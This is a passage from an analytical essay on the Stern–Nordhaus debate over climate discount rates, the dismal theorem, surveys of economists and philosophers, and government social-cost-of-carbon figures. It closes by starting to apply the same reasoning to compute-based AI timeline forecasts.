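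Most of the effect comes from σ. The value of one more unit of E, measured in ordinary goods, is proportional to (C/E)^(1/σ). When σ is 1, this value rises in proportion to consumption, which is close to what standard DICE implies by treating damage as a share of output. When σ is 0.5, it rises with the square of consumption. If consumption grows at 2% a year and the environment stays as it is, environmental goods become about 4% more valuable each year. Nordhaus's discount rate of 5.5% therefore becomes a net rate of 1.5% for a loss of these goods. An environmental loss in 100 years that would be worth £1 million at today's values has a present value of about £226,000, compared with £4,700 for the £1 million flood. Stern's 1.4% gives £249,000 for the flood, so scarcity alone raises the present value nearly as much as his discount rate does.

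In their main runs, Sterner and Persson used an older and higher set of values for ρ from Nordhaus, starting at 3% a year. They doubled DICE's damages in every run to allow for harm outside markets, so the difference between the first and last rows comes only from scarcity:

| Run | CO2 in the air around 2100 | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's ρ, one good | over 600 parts per million | eventually more than 3.5 °C |
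| Stern's ρ, one good | just under 450 | about 2 °C |
| Nordhaus's ρ, two goods | about 450 | slightly over 2 °C, then falling |

The two-good run starts with smaller emissions cuts than the run with Stern's ρ because environmental goods take time to become scarce, but its cuts later become larger. Sterner and Persson thought Stern was right about ρ. They wanted to show that his conclusion did not depend on it, and that the two arguments together would justify a stricter target than his.

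The result depends heavily on σ and γ, and nobody has measured either well. Raising σ to 1 makes the effect almost disappear, while raising γ to 20% brings emissions to zero by 2075. Sterner and Persson admitted that σ is hard to estimate for something as broad as "the environment". They argued that an average over many goods would be too high, because the goods that are hardest to replace come to dominate the total. That is plausible for drinking water, but their values also imply that environmental goods would rise from 10% to about 45% of the value of everything people enjoy after a century of 2% growth, and to about 85% after two centuries. For readers who find this hard to believe, a σ between 0.5 and 1 is probably more reasonable.

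### The dismal theorem

Nordhaus usually ran DICE with best guesses, and Hope ran PAGE with ranges that he had fixed in advance. Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) argued that nobody knows enough about the risk of disaster to fix those ranges, and that accounting for this uncertainty can matter more than the discount rate.

Climate physics gives one reason to expect a long tail of bad outcomes. Without feedbacks, doubling CO2 would warm the world by about 1.2 °C. Feedbacks raise this to 1.2/(1 − f), where f is their combined strength. The warming is 3 °C if f is 0.6, 6 °C if it is 0.8 and 12 °C if it is 0.9, so a small error in f can cause a large error in predicted warming. Weitzman inferred from 22 published studies a 5% chance of more than 7 °C and a 1% chance of more than 10 °C. He then added 0.067 to f for the carbon that thawing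 soils and other natural stores might release, which raised those temperatures to 11.5 °C and 22.6 °C. He rounded them down to 10 °C and 20 °C and called the results "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

The theorem itself is more abstract. It has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries away. Y is the logarithm of future consumption as a multiple of today's. Weitzman asked how much consumption people should give up now to provide one more guaranteed unit in the future. The answer is the expected value of

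M = βe^(−ηY)

where β is the weight on future welfare. An extra unit is worth more when people are poor, so M is largest in the worst outcomes. If Y follows a bell curve whose spread is known, the expected value of M is finite, because terrible outcomes become rarer faster than M rises.

But people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the spreads that fit the evidence turns the bell curve into a Student t distribution, which has fatter tails. The probability of a shock then shrinks only as a power of its size, while M grows exponentially. For large enough shocks, M grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of M is infinite however many observations there are.

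This conclusion requires that consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero and that people remain averse to risk however low it falls. It also requires a starting belief that gives enough probability to very large values of the spread. Weitzman used one proportional to s^(−k), where s is the spread and k can be any number. He defended this choice by arguing that a decision shouldn't depend on the units of measurement.

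If the model is taken literally, the infinity comes from outcomes with no practical meaning. Suppose η is 2 and the probability of consumption falling to e^(−y) of today's level shrinks in proportion to 1/y^20. The product of this probability and M falls until y reaches 10, and only then starts to grow. At that point, someone who now lives on £10,000 a year would have about 45 pence a year.

Weitzman knew this and put a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, scaled up to one whole life. If that value is 100 times yearly consumption, a rough figure for one person, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. If civilization as a whole is worth more, say 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is 0.1%. The expected value of M is finite with a floor, but the theorem shows that it rises without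 limit as the floor approaches zero, whatever the amount of evidence.

The choice of consumption floor matters a great deal even when all the values are finite. With η at 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 times as much as it is today if consumption falls to a floor of 1% of today's level, and a million times as much if the floor is 0.1%. A one-in-100,000 chance of hitting the floor therefore adds 0.1 to the expected value of a future unit with the 1% floor and 10 with the 0.1% floor, before time discounting. If consumption instead grew by 2% a year for 200 years, an extra unit would be worth only 0.00036 times as much as it is today. A very unlikely catastrophe could therefore outweigh everything that DICE calculates, even though nobody can measure its probability or the loss it would cause.

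### Nordhaus's reply

*An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters but considers the theorem's conditions too limited for most purposes. A later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), uses building codes to illustrate the problem. Planners who prepare for the worst earthquake in 100 years might ban houses within 100 metres of a fault. If preparing for rarer earthquakes hardly changes that distance, they can stop there. Under the theorem's conditions, the distance would keep growing as they prepared for rarer earthquakes, to 200 metres, 400 metres, a kilometre and beyond, and there would be no best policy.

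Nordhaus first objected to the welfare function in Weitzman's dismal theorem. If welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^20. No society behaves like that, and few people think it should. He also pointed out that the theorem doesn't account for what a policy would achieve. An enormous expected loss is a reason to act only if action reduces it, so if nothing could stop the worst asteroids, they would have no bearing on what to do.

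Nordhaus then tried to limit the tail by using 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that the warming from a doubling of CO2 is unlikely to exceed about 12 °C. A firm limit on warming would remove the infinity if it also limited the loss. But the share of output left at 12 °C depends on the damage function. The quadratic curve in the 2023 version of DICE leaves half, whereas the steeper curve that Weitzman proposed in 2012 leaves about 1%, which is also his floor for consumption.

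Nordhaus also collected historical figures on output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and found that it had fallen by more than half in about 1% of ten-year periods. The probability of a collapse shrank roughly as a power of its depth. He concluded that with a power of 3, η would have to be at least 4 to produce an infinite expectation, and that people aren't normally so averse to risk.

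Nordhaus's threshold appears to be off by one. If the probability that consumption falls below a fraction c of its old level shrinks like c^3, and an extra unit of consumption at that level is worth c^(−η), the expected value of an extra unit becomes infinite once η reaches 3. Nordhaus used an η of 2 in DICE in 2007, which is below that. But his estimates of this exponent for the deepest collapses were only about 2.3 or 2.4, with margins of error that include 2. These estimates are weak because the deepest observations all came from Liberia. They are also a poor guide to a worldwide disaster, because a collapsing country can usually trade with its neighbours and get help from abroad. So the historical record doesn't confirm Weitzman's assumptions, but it rules them out less clearly than Nordhaus thought.

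In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, Weitzman (2009) pointed out that Nordhaus used the same welfare function in all his own models. He argued that if this function gives absurd answers in extreme cases, results from DICE also depend on a questionable choice of equation. As a second example, he noted that DICE multiplies output by a damage factor, but a modeller could instead subtract the harm directly from welfare. When η is 2, subtracting is mathematically the same as using Sterner and Persson's two-good model with σ at 0.5, and it leads to much deeper emissions cuts. Modellers who multiplied out of habit had therefore made an undiscussed assumption about how easily people can replace what warming destroys.

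By then the argument was no longer about infinity. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the mathematics. Nordhaus agreed that extreme events are sometimes very important, but thought nobody had shown that they outweigh all other considerations in the case of climate change. Nordhaus seems right that the theorem doesn't justify any particular policy. Weitzman's claim that the answer can depend on a limit someone chose for convenience has held up better. Some recent models include random shocks to growth, and Cai notes that the modellers bound those shocks to keep expected welfare finite. That is reasonable, provided someone also checks whether changing the bounds changes the results.

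### "Close to useless"

Stern came to criticize the models more harshly than most of his opponents had. His 2013 article on their structure is subtitled "Grafting Gross Underestimation of Risk onto Already Narrow Science Models". He blamed the underestimation on how economists build the models. By Pindyck's account, Stern argued that the damage functions ignore many possible effects of warming, including catastrophic ones. In *Endogenous Growth, Convexity of Damage and Climate Risk*, Dietz and Stern (2015) changed DICE's equations and found that it, too, could support deep emissions cuts.

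Weitzman's view had changed only in part. In his 2007 review, he had already complained that Stern's team used PAGE but wouldn't commit to it. The Stern Review treated PAGE's results as suggestive and rested much of its case on the claim that warming beyond about 3 °C was too dangerous. Weitzman had some sympathy with that intuition but wanted it in a form that other people could check.

Pindyck went further and called the models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". Besides objecting to the damage function, he complained that users can choose the discount rate and that the models provide no information about catastrophes, which he considered the main reason to worry. He observed that if Stern and Nordhaus had swapped assumptions, Stern would have found a low social cost of carbon and Nordhaus a high one. He took this to show that a modeller can get almost any result.

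Pindyck objected to using the models to produce a number for policy, but he didn't think ignorance was a reason to wait. He compared climate policy to insurance, and he compared analysing it to Cold War studies of nuclear war, in which analysts had no data but could still discuss which outcomes were plausible. He also credited Nordhaus's early work with helping economists understand how emissions, temperature and growth affect one another.

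His example of exchanged assumptions can also be used to defend the models. A model that gives $20 with one set of inputs and $200 with another is bad for measuring the social cost of carbon, but it can help explain why two people disagree about it. Weitzman defended models on similar grounds in 2007, when he asked how anyone could evaluate advice like Stern's except in a model with clearly stated assumptions. The dispute over scarce environmental goods supports his point. The claim that nature is irreplaceable is hard to argue with, but once Sterner and Persson had expressed it as a σ of 0.5, anyone could try 1 and see most of the effect disappear. Likewise, Nordhaus could identify exactly which conditions of the dismal theorem he rejected.

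This defence only partly answers Pindyck's objection, because governments do use the numbers. It also covers only assumptions that somebody has written into a model.

### What 1,823 estimates have in common

By 2020, economists had tried many changes to the structure of DICE and similar models, usually one or two at a time. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 studies published since 2000. For the years around 2020, the mean was $132 per tonne of CO2 and the median was $39, because a few estimates were extremely high.

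They recorded the discount rate and other inputs behind each estimate, and whether the model included any of nine structural features that older versions of DICE lacked. These included tipping points, damage to economic growth and goods that are hard to replace. They then calculated how much of the variation in the estimates each input or feature explained. Discounting had the largest share, 25% of the explained variance, but discounting, η and the parameters of the damage function together accounted for only 35%.

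Moore and colleagues attribute most of the rest to structure and uncertainty about models, which may overstate the role of structure. The largest item, at 24%, mainly reflects which model the economists used, and models such as DICE and PAGE differ in their parameters as well as their equations. Without that item, the structural features explain about 34%, roughly as much as discounting and damage parameters. That is still far more than the original Stern–Nordhaus comparison suggested.

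They also sent a survey to 176 authors of these studies, and 48 completed it. On average, these 48 put the mean published estimate at $60 and their own best estimate at $142. They then divided the $82 difference among its causes. The table compares some of their answers with the shares of variance, although the categories don't match exactly:

| Input or feature | Share of explained variance | Part of the $82 gap |
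|---|---|---|
| Discounting (in the survey, pure time preference) | 25% | $9 |
| Elasticity of marginal utility | 4% | $4 |
| Damage function | 6% | $16 |
| Damage to growth | 13% | $8 |
| Goods that are hard to replace | 5% | $13 |
| Tipping points in the climate | 0% | $7 |
| Extra weight on harm to poor people | 3% | $6 |
| Description of the climate and carbon cycle | 7% | $3 |

All the structural items in the survey, including some not in the table, add up to $56, or about two-thirds of the gap. The authors thought that a few omissions worked the other way. In their view, the published estimates gave too little credit to adaptation, technical progress and learning, which made them about $8 too high. (The amounts are in dollars, though the article's text gives several of them as percentages.)

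Discounting explains more of the variation among published estimates than any other input does. But it explains only $9 of the gap, which is the amount by which these economists think the estimates are too low as a group. A harm that every model leaves out adds to the gap but not to the variation.

The survey has obvious weaknesses. Most of the people invited didn't complete it, and economists who have published on tipping points or scarce environmental goods probably think those subjects matter. The respondents also underestimated the mean of the published estimates, which is $132. They thought it was a little under half their own estimate of $142. Since their own estimate is close to the true published mean, one could conclude that the published estimates are about right on average. Moore and colleagues conclude instead that the respondents were better at judging proportions than dollar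 amounts. When they reweighted the published estimates to match the experts' views on structure and discounting, the mean rose to $283, a little over double the published mean. The similar ratios are some evidence for their reading, though both draw on the same survey.

### Disagreements without an input

Exchanging parameters between models can reveal a disagreement only if the models have a parameter for it. DICE and PAGE both had parameters for pure time preference (ρ) and the elasticity of marginal utility (η), but neither had one for how easily other goods can substitute for nature (σ). If the two sides disagreed about that substitution, exchanging parameters could not have shown it.

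The same selection effect influences the variance shares. If a feature multiplies estimates by a fixed amount, its contribution to the variance is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of estimates that include it. The contribution is about 13 times as large when half of the estimates include the feature as when 2% do. Moore and colleagues found climate tipping points in only about 2% of the literature, and tipping points explained 0% of the variance. Discounting, by contrast, enters every estimate, and economists routinely try several rates in the same paper. The calculation also removes differences between papers' average estimates, so the remaining variance comes mostly from what researchers varied within each paper.

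When a model has no input for the subject of a disagreement, the disagreement can also show up in a different input. Suppose that in 2007 an economist had accepted Nordhaus's discount rate but believed that environmental goods would become scarce in the way Sterner and Persson described. This economist would have found standard DICE's carbon price far too low, and could have raised it by lowering ρ, since a net rate of 1.5% on environmental losses is close to Stern's 1.4%. If the economist and Nordhaus had then exchanged parameters, their whole disagreement would have appeared to be about the discount rate, although they agreed about discounting. There is no evidence that Stern did this, and he gave independent reasons for his ρ, but exchanging parameters alone couldn't have ruled it out.

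Governments' figures may also show the effect of the models' structure. In *How Should We Value the Future?*, a Cato Institute article, Kemp and Van Doren (2025) note that the official American social cost of carbon went from $42 under Obama to $7 or less in Trump's first term, then to $190 under Biden. They attribute much of this to the discount rate, probably rightly. But officials who take their estimates from a few similar models will mostly disagree by choosing different values for the inputs those models provide.

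The limitation isn't permanent, because once someone has written a missing equation, other people can turn it into a setting. Cai describes a version of DICE in which the share of output left after damage is

(1 − J)/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

J, the term for tipping-point damage, is zero until the climate passes a tipping point, and the chance of that rises with temperature. Fixing J at zero restores DICE's original damage function, so two people can run the model with and without tipping points, just as they can run it with two values of ρ, the rate of pure time preference. In one study that used this approach, including five interacting tipping points raised the initial social cost of carbon nearly eightfold.

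Moore and colleagues coded each of the nine features as present or absent and trained a statistical model on the published estimates, which let them switch features on together. With discounting and everything else unchanged, going from no features to all nine raised the median estimate from $124 to $245. This is less reliable than running a real model with all nine, which hardly anyone has built, because the statistical model can't predict how features would interact if no published study has combined them. Another method, which combined the separate effect of each feature with the survey results, gave a mean of $633 instead of $283.

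An on-off setting can also hide the reason for a disagreement. Someone who switches off damage to growth may think that warming doesn't slow growth, or that it does but the published estimates of how much are unreliable. Someone who switches off extra weight on harm to poor people may object on ethical grounds. The survey asked authors whether including each feature improved an estimate, but it didn't separate these reasons for answering no.

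## Whether locating the disagreement helped to resolve it

By 2007 economists knew that most of the gap between Stern's and Nordhaus's carbon prices came from the discount rate. Knowing this could have helped them agree on a rate, or at least on whether choosing one is a matter of ethics or of evidence. It could also have helped them agree on climate policy despite disagreeing about the rate, or helped researchers find better questions even if nobody changed their mind. In practice, it seems to have helped research the most and government policy the least.

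### A rate most experts can accept

In 2014 four economists set out to learn what specialists thought about each part of the discount rate as well as the total. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, searched leading economics journals for people who had written about social discounting since 2000. They found 627 and used replies from 197, of whom 185 gave numbers. The questions were about worldwide averages over more than 100 years:

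| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 0 to 10% |
| Pure time preference (ρ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0 to 8% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth of consumption per person (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | −2 to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 0 to 6% |

Each expert also gave the lowest and highest discount rates they would be comfortable recommending. More than three-quarters gave a range that included 2%, and 92% would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. These rates are much closer to Stern's 1.4% than to Nordhaus's 5.5%.

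This agreement is looser than it sounds, because the £1 million flood in 100 years is worth £370,000 today at 1% and £52,000 at 3%. The question also left out part of the original dispute, since Drupp and colleagues asked for the rate on guaranteed payoffs, whereas Nordhaus's 5.5% was the return on ordinary, risky capital. An economist could accept 2% for a guaranteed payoff and still side with Nordhaus if they thought the benefits of cutting emissions rise and fall with the rest of the economy.

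It's also unclear whether the dispute contributed much to the agreement. In a survey that Weitzman published in 2001, five years before the Stern Review, more than 2,000 economists gave rates from −3% to 27%, with a median of 3%. The most common answer was already 2%. Stern's arguments may have helped to lower the median, but Weitzman surveyed a different group and asked a different question, and interest rates fell between the two surveys.

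### What an agreed 2% conceals

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had published on discounting. They identified 46, and 29 replied. Only 15 answered any numerical questions, and 11 named a discount rate. Their average was 2.27%, the same as the economists' average to two decimal places, and all but one would accept 2%. With so few answers, such a close match must be partly luck.

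The philosophers arrived at 2% for different reasons than the economists. In the working-paper version, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, 64% of the philosophers who gave a value for ρ chose zero, compared with 25% of the economists. To run DICE, Nesje and colleagues used the medians from the ten philosophers who gave both parameters, a ρ of 0.075% and an η of 1.25, compared with the economists' medians of 0.5% and 1. If consumption grows by 1.7% a year, as the economists forecast on average, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of 2.2% for both groups. If growth stops, the philosophers' rate falls to 0.075% and the economists' to 0.5%. If consumption shrinks by 1% a year, the rates are about −1.2% and −0.5%. The two groups therefore agree on the rate if consumption grows as forecast, but disagree if people are poorer than expected, when the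 damage from warming would matter most.

Only about a fifth of the economists recommended the rate that their own ρ, η and g imply. The Ramsey rate implied by their answers averaged 3.5%, more than a percentage point above the average rate they recommended. One good reason to recommend a lower rate is uncertainty about growth. If growth varies randomly from year to year with variance v, the Ramsey rate falls by ½η(η + 1)v, because people will give up more now to guard against a poor future. Drupp and colleagues cite an estimate by Christian Gollier that this lowers the rate by about one percentage point on average across countries.

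Other experts seem to have used the discount rate to express objections that the Ramsey rule has no term for. Those who commented on environmental scarcity recommended rates about one percentage point lower than the rest, and those who mentioned uncertainty recommended rates 0.7 points lower. The experts chose what to comment on, so this is only a correlation. One philosopher wanted an η of 0 for wrongful harm to future people, including climate change, and 1.5 for everything else. Standard DICE accepts only one η, so it can't represent that view.

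When Nesje and colleagues ran an updated DICE with each group's median parameters, the social cost of carbon in 2020 was $219 per tonne of CO2 for the philosophers and $227 for the economists. Warming reached about 1.4 °C by 2100 in both cases. This is agreement on policy of a sort, but much of it comes from the model. Hänsel and colleagues had already updated DICE's climate and damage equations, and with all their changes even Nordhaus's discounting leads to only 2.0 °C. The carbon price also depends on how one summarizes each group's views. No philosopher held the median pair of values. Running the model separately for each expert and taking the median result gives $112 for the philosophers and $130 for the economists. These prices are still close to each other, but they are little more than half the earlier ones.

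### Ethics or evidence

Stern thought that ρ and η were mainly ethical choices, while Nordhaus inferred them from market returns. Drupp and colleagues asked economists and philosophers how much weight a government should give to justice towards future generations and how much to expected returns on financial assets. About 80% of the economists wanted some of each, while 14% would rely on justice alone and 5% on returns alone. The average weight on justice was 62% among economists and 79% among philosophers.

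Most experts reject relying solely on Stern's method or Nordhaus's, which is some progress. It may be less than it appears, because the most common answer was to weight the two methods equally, an easy choice for anyone unsure what the question meant. One philosopher refused to assign weights, arguing that nobody can work out what justice requires until they know the facts. The choice of method also still predicts the recommended rate. Drupp and colleagues estimate that an economist who relies only on returns recommends a rate about two percentage points higher than one who relies only on justice.

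Millner and Heal, in *Choosing the Future*, concluded that some of these ethical disagreements are permanent and that economists should look for fair ways to combine different views. However, different ways of combining them give different values of ρ. Heal, Kaufman and Millner (2023), in *Discounting the Distant Future*, describe a system of repeated votes that leads to the median ρ of 0.5% when people anticipate how later votes will go. Another rule, which takes account of every generation's preferences, gives a ρ lower than any of the views it combines. Economists who disagree about ρ can therefore disagree about which rule to use for the same reasons.

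### Planners who admit they may be wrong

Antony Millner, one of the economists behind those proposals, also tried a method that doesn't combine anybody's views. The planners in Millner (2020), *Nondogmatic Social Discounting*, each hold their own values of ρ and η but accept that they may change their minds, and they care how the world will look to them if they do. In a version with two views, a planner who holds the first one values the future as

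V₁ = U₁ + β₁[(1 − p)V₁′ + pV₂′]

U₁ is this year's welfare as she measures it, β₁ is 1/(1 + ρ₁), and p is the chance that she will switch to the second view by next year. V₁′ and V₂′ are next year's valuations under each view. A planner who holds the second view has the same equation with the two views swapped. Next year's valuations mix the views in the same way, as do those of every later year. Far enough ahead, both planners' weights on future welfare therefore shrink at the same yearly rate.

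Suppose that Stern, with a ρ of 0.1%, and Nordhaus, with a ρ of 1.5%, each allowed a 2.5% chance every year of adopting the other's value. Without that chance, Stern gives welfare a century from now 90% of the weight of welfare today, and Nordhaus gives it 23%. With it, the weights are 55% and 42%. After that, both weights fall by about 0.7% a year, so Nordhaus's stays about a quarter lower than Stern's. The remaining gap exists because they still disagree about the early decades.

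If consumption keeps growing, the lowest η in the group eventually prevails, because the valuation that uses it comes to account for nearly all of the total. In the example η would be 1, and at 2% growth both men's long-run rate would be about 2.7%.

*Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (Jaakkola and Millner, 2022) tested how allowing planners to reconsider their views affects the social cost of carbon. That cost includes harm in the near future, where such planners still disagree, as well as distant harm. Jaakkola and Millner grouped 173 pairs of ρ and η from Drupp and colleagues' survey into ten typical views, then ran a simplified DICE with a planner of each type in charge. In their model, a planner who reconsiders is more likely to adopt a view that many experts hold.

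| How often planners reconsider, on average | Social cost of carbon in 2015, per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|
| Never | $3 to $459 |
| Once in 40 years | $27 to $126 |
| Once in 10 years | $46 to $96 |

Much of the narrowing comes from the $459 planner, whose ρ and η are both about 0.4, far from the others' values. But the fourth-largest of the ten groups holds that view, so it is hard to dismiss as an oddity. The narrowing is stronger when the most extreme tenth of the experts is left out, with the range shrinking from $13–$459 to $68–$126 if planners reconsider once in 40 years.

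Jaakkola and Millner point out that when planners allow for a change of mind, their carbon prices can move further apart. This can happen when two planners start with the same price for different reasons, one with a low ρ and the other with a low η. The philosophers and economists who agree on a carbon price of about $220 are in roughly this position. The planners also have doubts only about ρ and η, and they all use the same damage function.

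Someone who thinks it wrong to count people for less because they are born later may see a future change of mind as a mistake to guard against, and so have no reason to give it any weight now. In an earlier draft, *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, Millner justified much the same mathematics differently, arguing that experts should not impose their views on later people who disagree. That directly answers Nordhaus's complaint about "Government House utilitarianism", but it requires Stern to respect preferences he thinks are unjust. The model shows how much difference it would make if Stern and Nordhaus gave a little weight to the possibility of changing their minds, but it doesn't establish whether either of them should.

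### What governments did

Official American discount rates started very high. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, traces them from the first guidelines of the White House budget office. A British rate is included for comparison, and the last column applies each rate to the £1 million flood:

| Official rate, after inflation | Value today of £1 million of damage in 100 years |
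|---|---|
| United States, before 1992: 10% | £73 |
| United States, from 1992: 7% | £1,150 |
| United States, lower of two rates from 2003: 3% | £52,000 |
| United States, 2023 revision: 2% | £138,000 |
| United Kingdom: 3.5% | £32,000 |

The last American figure is slightly too low, because the 2023 guidance lowered the rate for distant effects. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the rate declined from 2% to 1.1% for effects after 2163.

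In the same month, November 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* replaced an interim federal social cost of carbon of $51 per tonne of CO2 for 2020, which used a 3% discount rate, with a central figure of $190 at 2%. The change in discount rate explains only part of this increase, as E&E News' *4 things to know about EPA's new climate damage metric* noted. *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases* supports this, giving a new estimate of $120 even at 2.5%.

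The EPA's 2% matches the economists' median, but the agency avoided the ethical argument. According to Heal and colleagues, it fitted a simple model of consumers to the interest on ten-year government bonds and extrapolated the result over hundreds of years. The agency reasoned as Nordhaus did, but from bonds instead of capital, and arrived at a number not far from Stern's. Heal and colleagues shared Stern's objection that later generations take no part in markets, and added that the same model fits the prices of riskier assets badly. They still had some sympathy for the agency, because officials who expect a lawsuit would much rather point to market data than defend a moral judgement.

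Market data didn't settle the rate either. Cordes, who had reviewed a draft of the 2023 guidance for the budget office, thought central banks had held interest rates artificially low in the years the guidance used. He suggested 3%, with 2% and 4 or 5% as alternatives.

After the change of government, President Trump ordered the budget office to restore the 2003 guidance (quoted in EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*). In May 2025, Clark (2025), who was then in charge of regulatory review at the White House, told agencies in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* to stop putting a dollar value on emissions unless the law requires it, and expected such cases to be "few to none". He listed eight uncertainties that in his view made the estimates misleading. The last is which discount rate to use, but the first is whether emissions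 are changing the climate at all, so it's hard to believe that settling the discount rate would have changed the decision.

That remained the American position in late 2026. In February the EPA withdrew its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, along with its emission standards for vehicles. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* explains that the agency's analysis left out the cost of the extra emissions. Discounting still affected the rest of the calculation. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports net savings in every scenario at a 7% discount rate, but results ranging from a $180 billion loss to a $920 billion saving at 3%. In September the EPA also repealed most of its carbon standards for power plants, and GAO lists 16 November as the effective date.

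The argument over the power plant rule also shows that the dispute had moved beyond the discount rate. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, complained that the EPA had valued the rule's climate benefits at $270 billion. R Street estimated them at $1.2 billion to $7.3 billion, using an older carbon price, counting only harm within the United States and discounting at 3 to 7%. Raising the discount rate from 3% to 7% cut the estimate by a factor of six. But even at 3%, R Street's estimate was 37 times smaller than the EPA's, probably mostly because it left out harm to other countries. Stern and Nordhaus both counted harm to the whole world, so nobody could have found this disagreement by comparing their models.

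The British government commissioned the Stern Review but doesn't use Stern's rate. The Treasury had adopted the Ramsey rule by 2003, and Cordes gives the Treasury's current inputs as a ρ of 1.5%, an η of 1 and growth of 2%, which give a rate of 3.5%. The η is the same as Stern's, but the ρ is the one Nordhaus used in 2007.

### Whether discounting crowded out other questions

Espagne and colleagues complained in 2012 that the debate had concentrated too much on discounting. A stronger charge is that this focus delayed work on damage and catastrophic risk, which turned out to matter about as much as the discount rate. The dates seem to fit this charge, since discounting dominated the argument in 2006 and 2007, while Pindyck's attack on the damage function appeared in 2013, Burke and colleagues' study of growth in 2015, and Howard and Sterner's survey of damage estimates in 2017. Few of the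 estimates that Moore and colleagues collected included climate tipping points.

None of this shows that the dispute over ρ held back research on damage. Studies of damage also needed long records of weather and income, and economists might have taken just as long to produce those studies without the dispute. There appears to be no research on whether the dispute led researchers or funders to turn away from damage, so the claim that it did rests on the order in which papers came out.

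That order is also evidence against the charge, because the quarrel about discounting prompted several economists to raise the other questions. Weitzman made his argument about catastrophe in his review of Stern's report. Baer criticized PAGE's treatment of the ice sheets in 2007, and in the same year Stern's own team showed how strongly their results depended on the exponent in the damage function. Sterner and Persson published their model of scarce environmental goods a year later, with a title that played on Stern's name.

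The discount rate and catastrophic risk are also hard to separate. Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less about the evidence for catastrophes than about which remote possibilities an economist should take into account. He thinks this choice depends on some of the same ethical reasons as the discount rate, so nobody can judge an argument for a particular rate without asking what it implies about catastrophes. Dethier does think some economists wasted effort by treating this as a technical problem. That complaint is more plausible than the one about crowding out, since it concerns how economists approached risk and doesn't require them to have neglected it.

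Locating the disagreement clearly helped research on discounting. Drupp and colleagues cite the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus as an example of why economists needed to know where they disagreed, so they asked for ρ and η separately. Hänsel, Nesje, Jaakkola and their co-authors could then put the answers directly into DICE. Official estimates improved their treatment of discounting and damages at the same time. The EPA's 2023 estimates linked the discount rate to economic growth, as the National Academies of Sciences had advised, and Resources for the Future judged in *Updated Estimates of the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* that they met all of the Academies' near-term recommendations. The EPA also used three damage functions that, according to the Institute for Policy Integrity, researchers had published in the previous several years.

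## Shared models in disputes over AI timelines

Since 2020, several AI forecasters have used shared models to argue about timelines. Hardly anyone has run each side's inputs through the other side's model, as economists roughly did with DICE and PAGE, so it often takes some judgement to tell whether two forecasters have found the source of their disagreement or only restated it in numbers.

### From computing power to a date

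Most of these models start from compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. The forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train an AI with a given ability, and then when a developer will be able to afford it. That depends on how fast spending grows, hardware gets cheaper, and algorithms improve. Because a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations, forecasters usually count it as extra hardware and call the total "effective compute". An algorithm that is ten times as efficient raises effective compute tenfold, just as a tenfold increase in spending does.

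If developers are R powers of ten short of the requirement, and spending, hardware and algorithms add s, h and a powers of ten a year, the wait in years is

R ÷ (s + h + a)

Real models also limit how far spending can grow, and they draw the inputs from probability distributions, so they produce a spread of dates.

In a hypothetical dispute, forecaster A thinks that AI needs six more orders of magnitude of effective compute and that developers will add one a year. Forecaster B thinks it needs twelve and that developers will add half an order of magnitude a year.

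| | One power a year | Half a power a year |
|---|---|---|
| Six powers needed | 6 years (A) | 12 years |
| Twelve powers needed | 12 years | 24 years (B) |

Replacing either of A's inputs with B's raises A's forecast from 6 years to 12, and replacing either of B's with A's lowers B's forecast from 24 years to 12, so neither input alone explains the gap. Each input doubles the wait, so each accounts for half of the gap when it is measured as a ratio. If the gap is measured in years, starting from A's forecast, the first input changed adds 6 years and the second adds 12, regardless of which is changed first.

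The two forecasters also have different cruxes. Suppose both would support an expensive precaution only if the AI were less than 15 years away. B forecasts 24 years and opposes the precaution, but would support it after changing their mind about either input. A forecasts 6 years and supports it. Changing one input would move A's forecast only to 12 years, so A would have to change both to oppose the precaution. An argument about the growth rate alone could therefore change B's position but not A's.

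A finer breakdown can help. Suppose B's half a power consists of 0.2 from spending, 0.15 from hardware and 0.15 from algorithms, whereas A expects 0.4, 0.15 and 0.45. They agree on hardware, so they have no reason to discuss it. If B adopts only A's view of algorithms, the wait falls from 24 years to 15, and if B adopts only A's view of spending, it falls to about 17.

### Biological anchors

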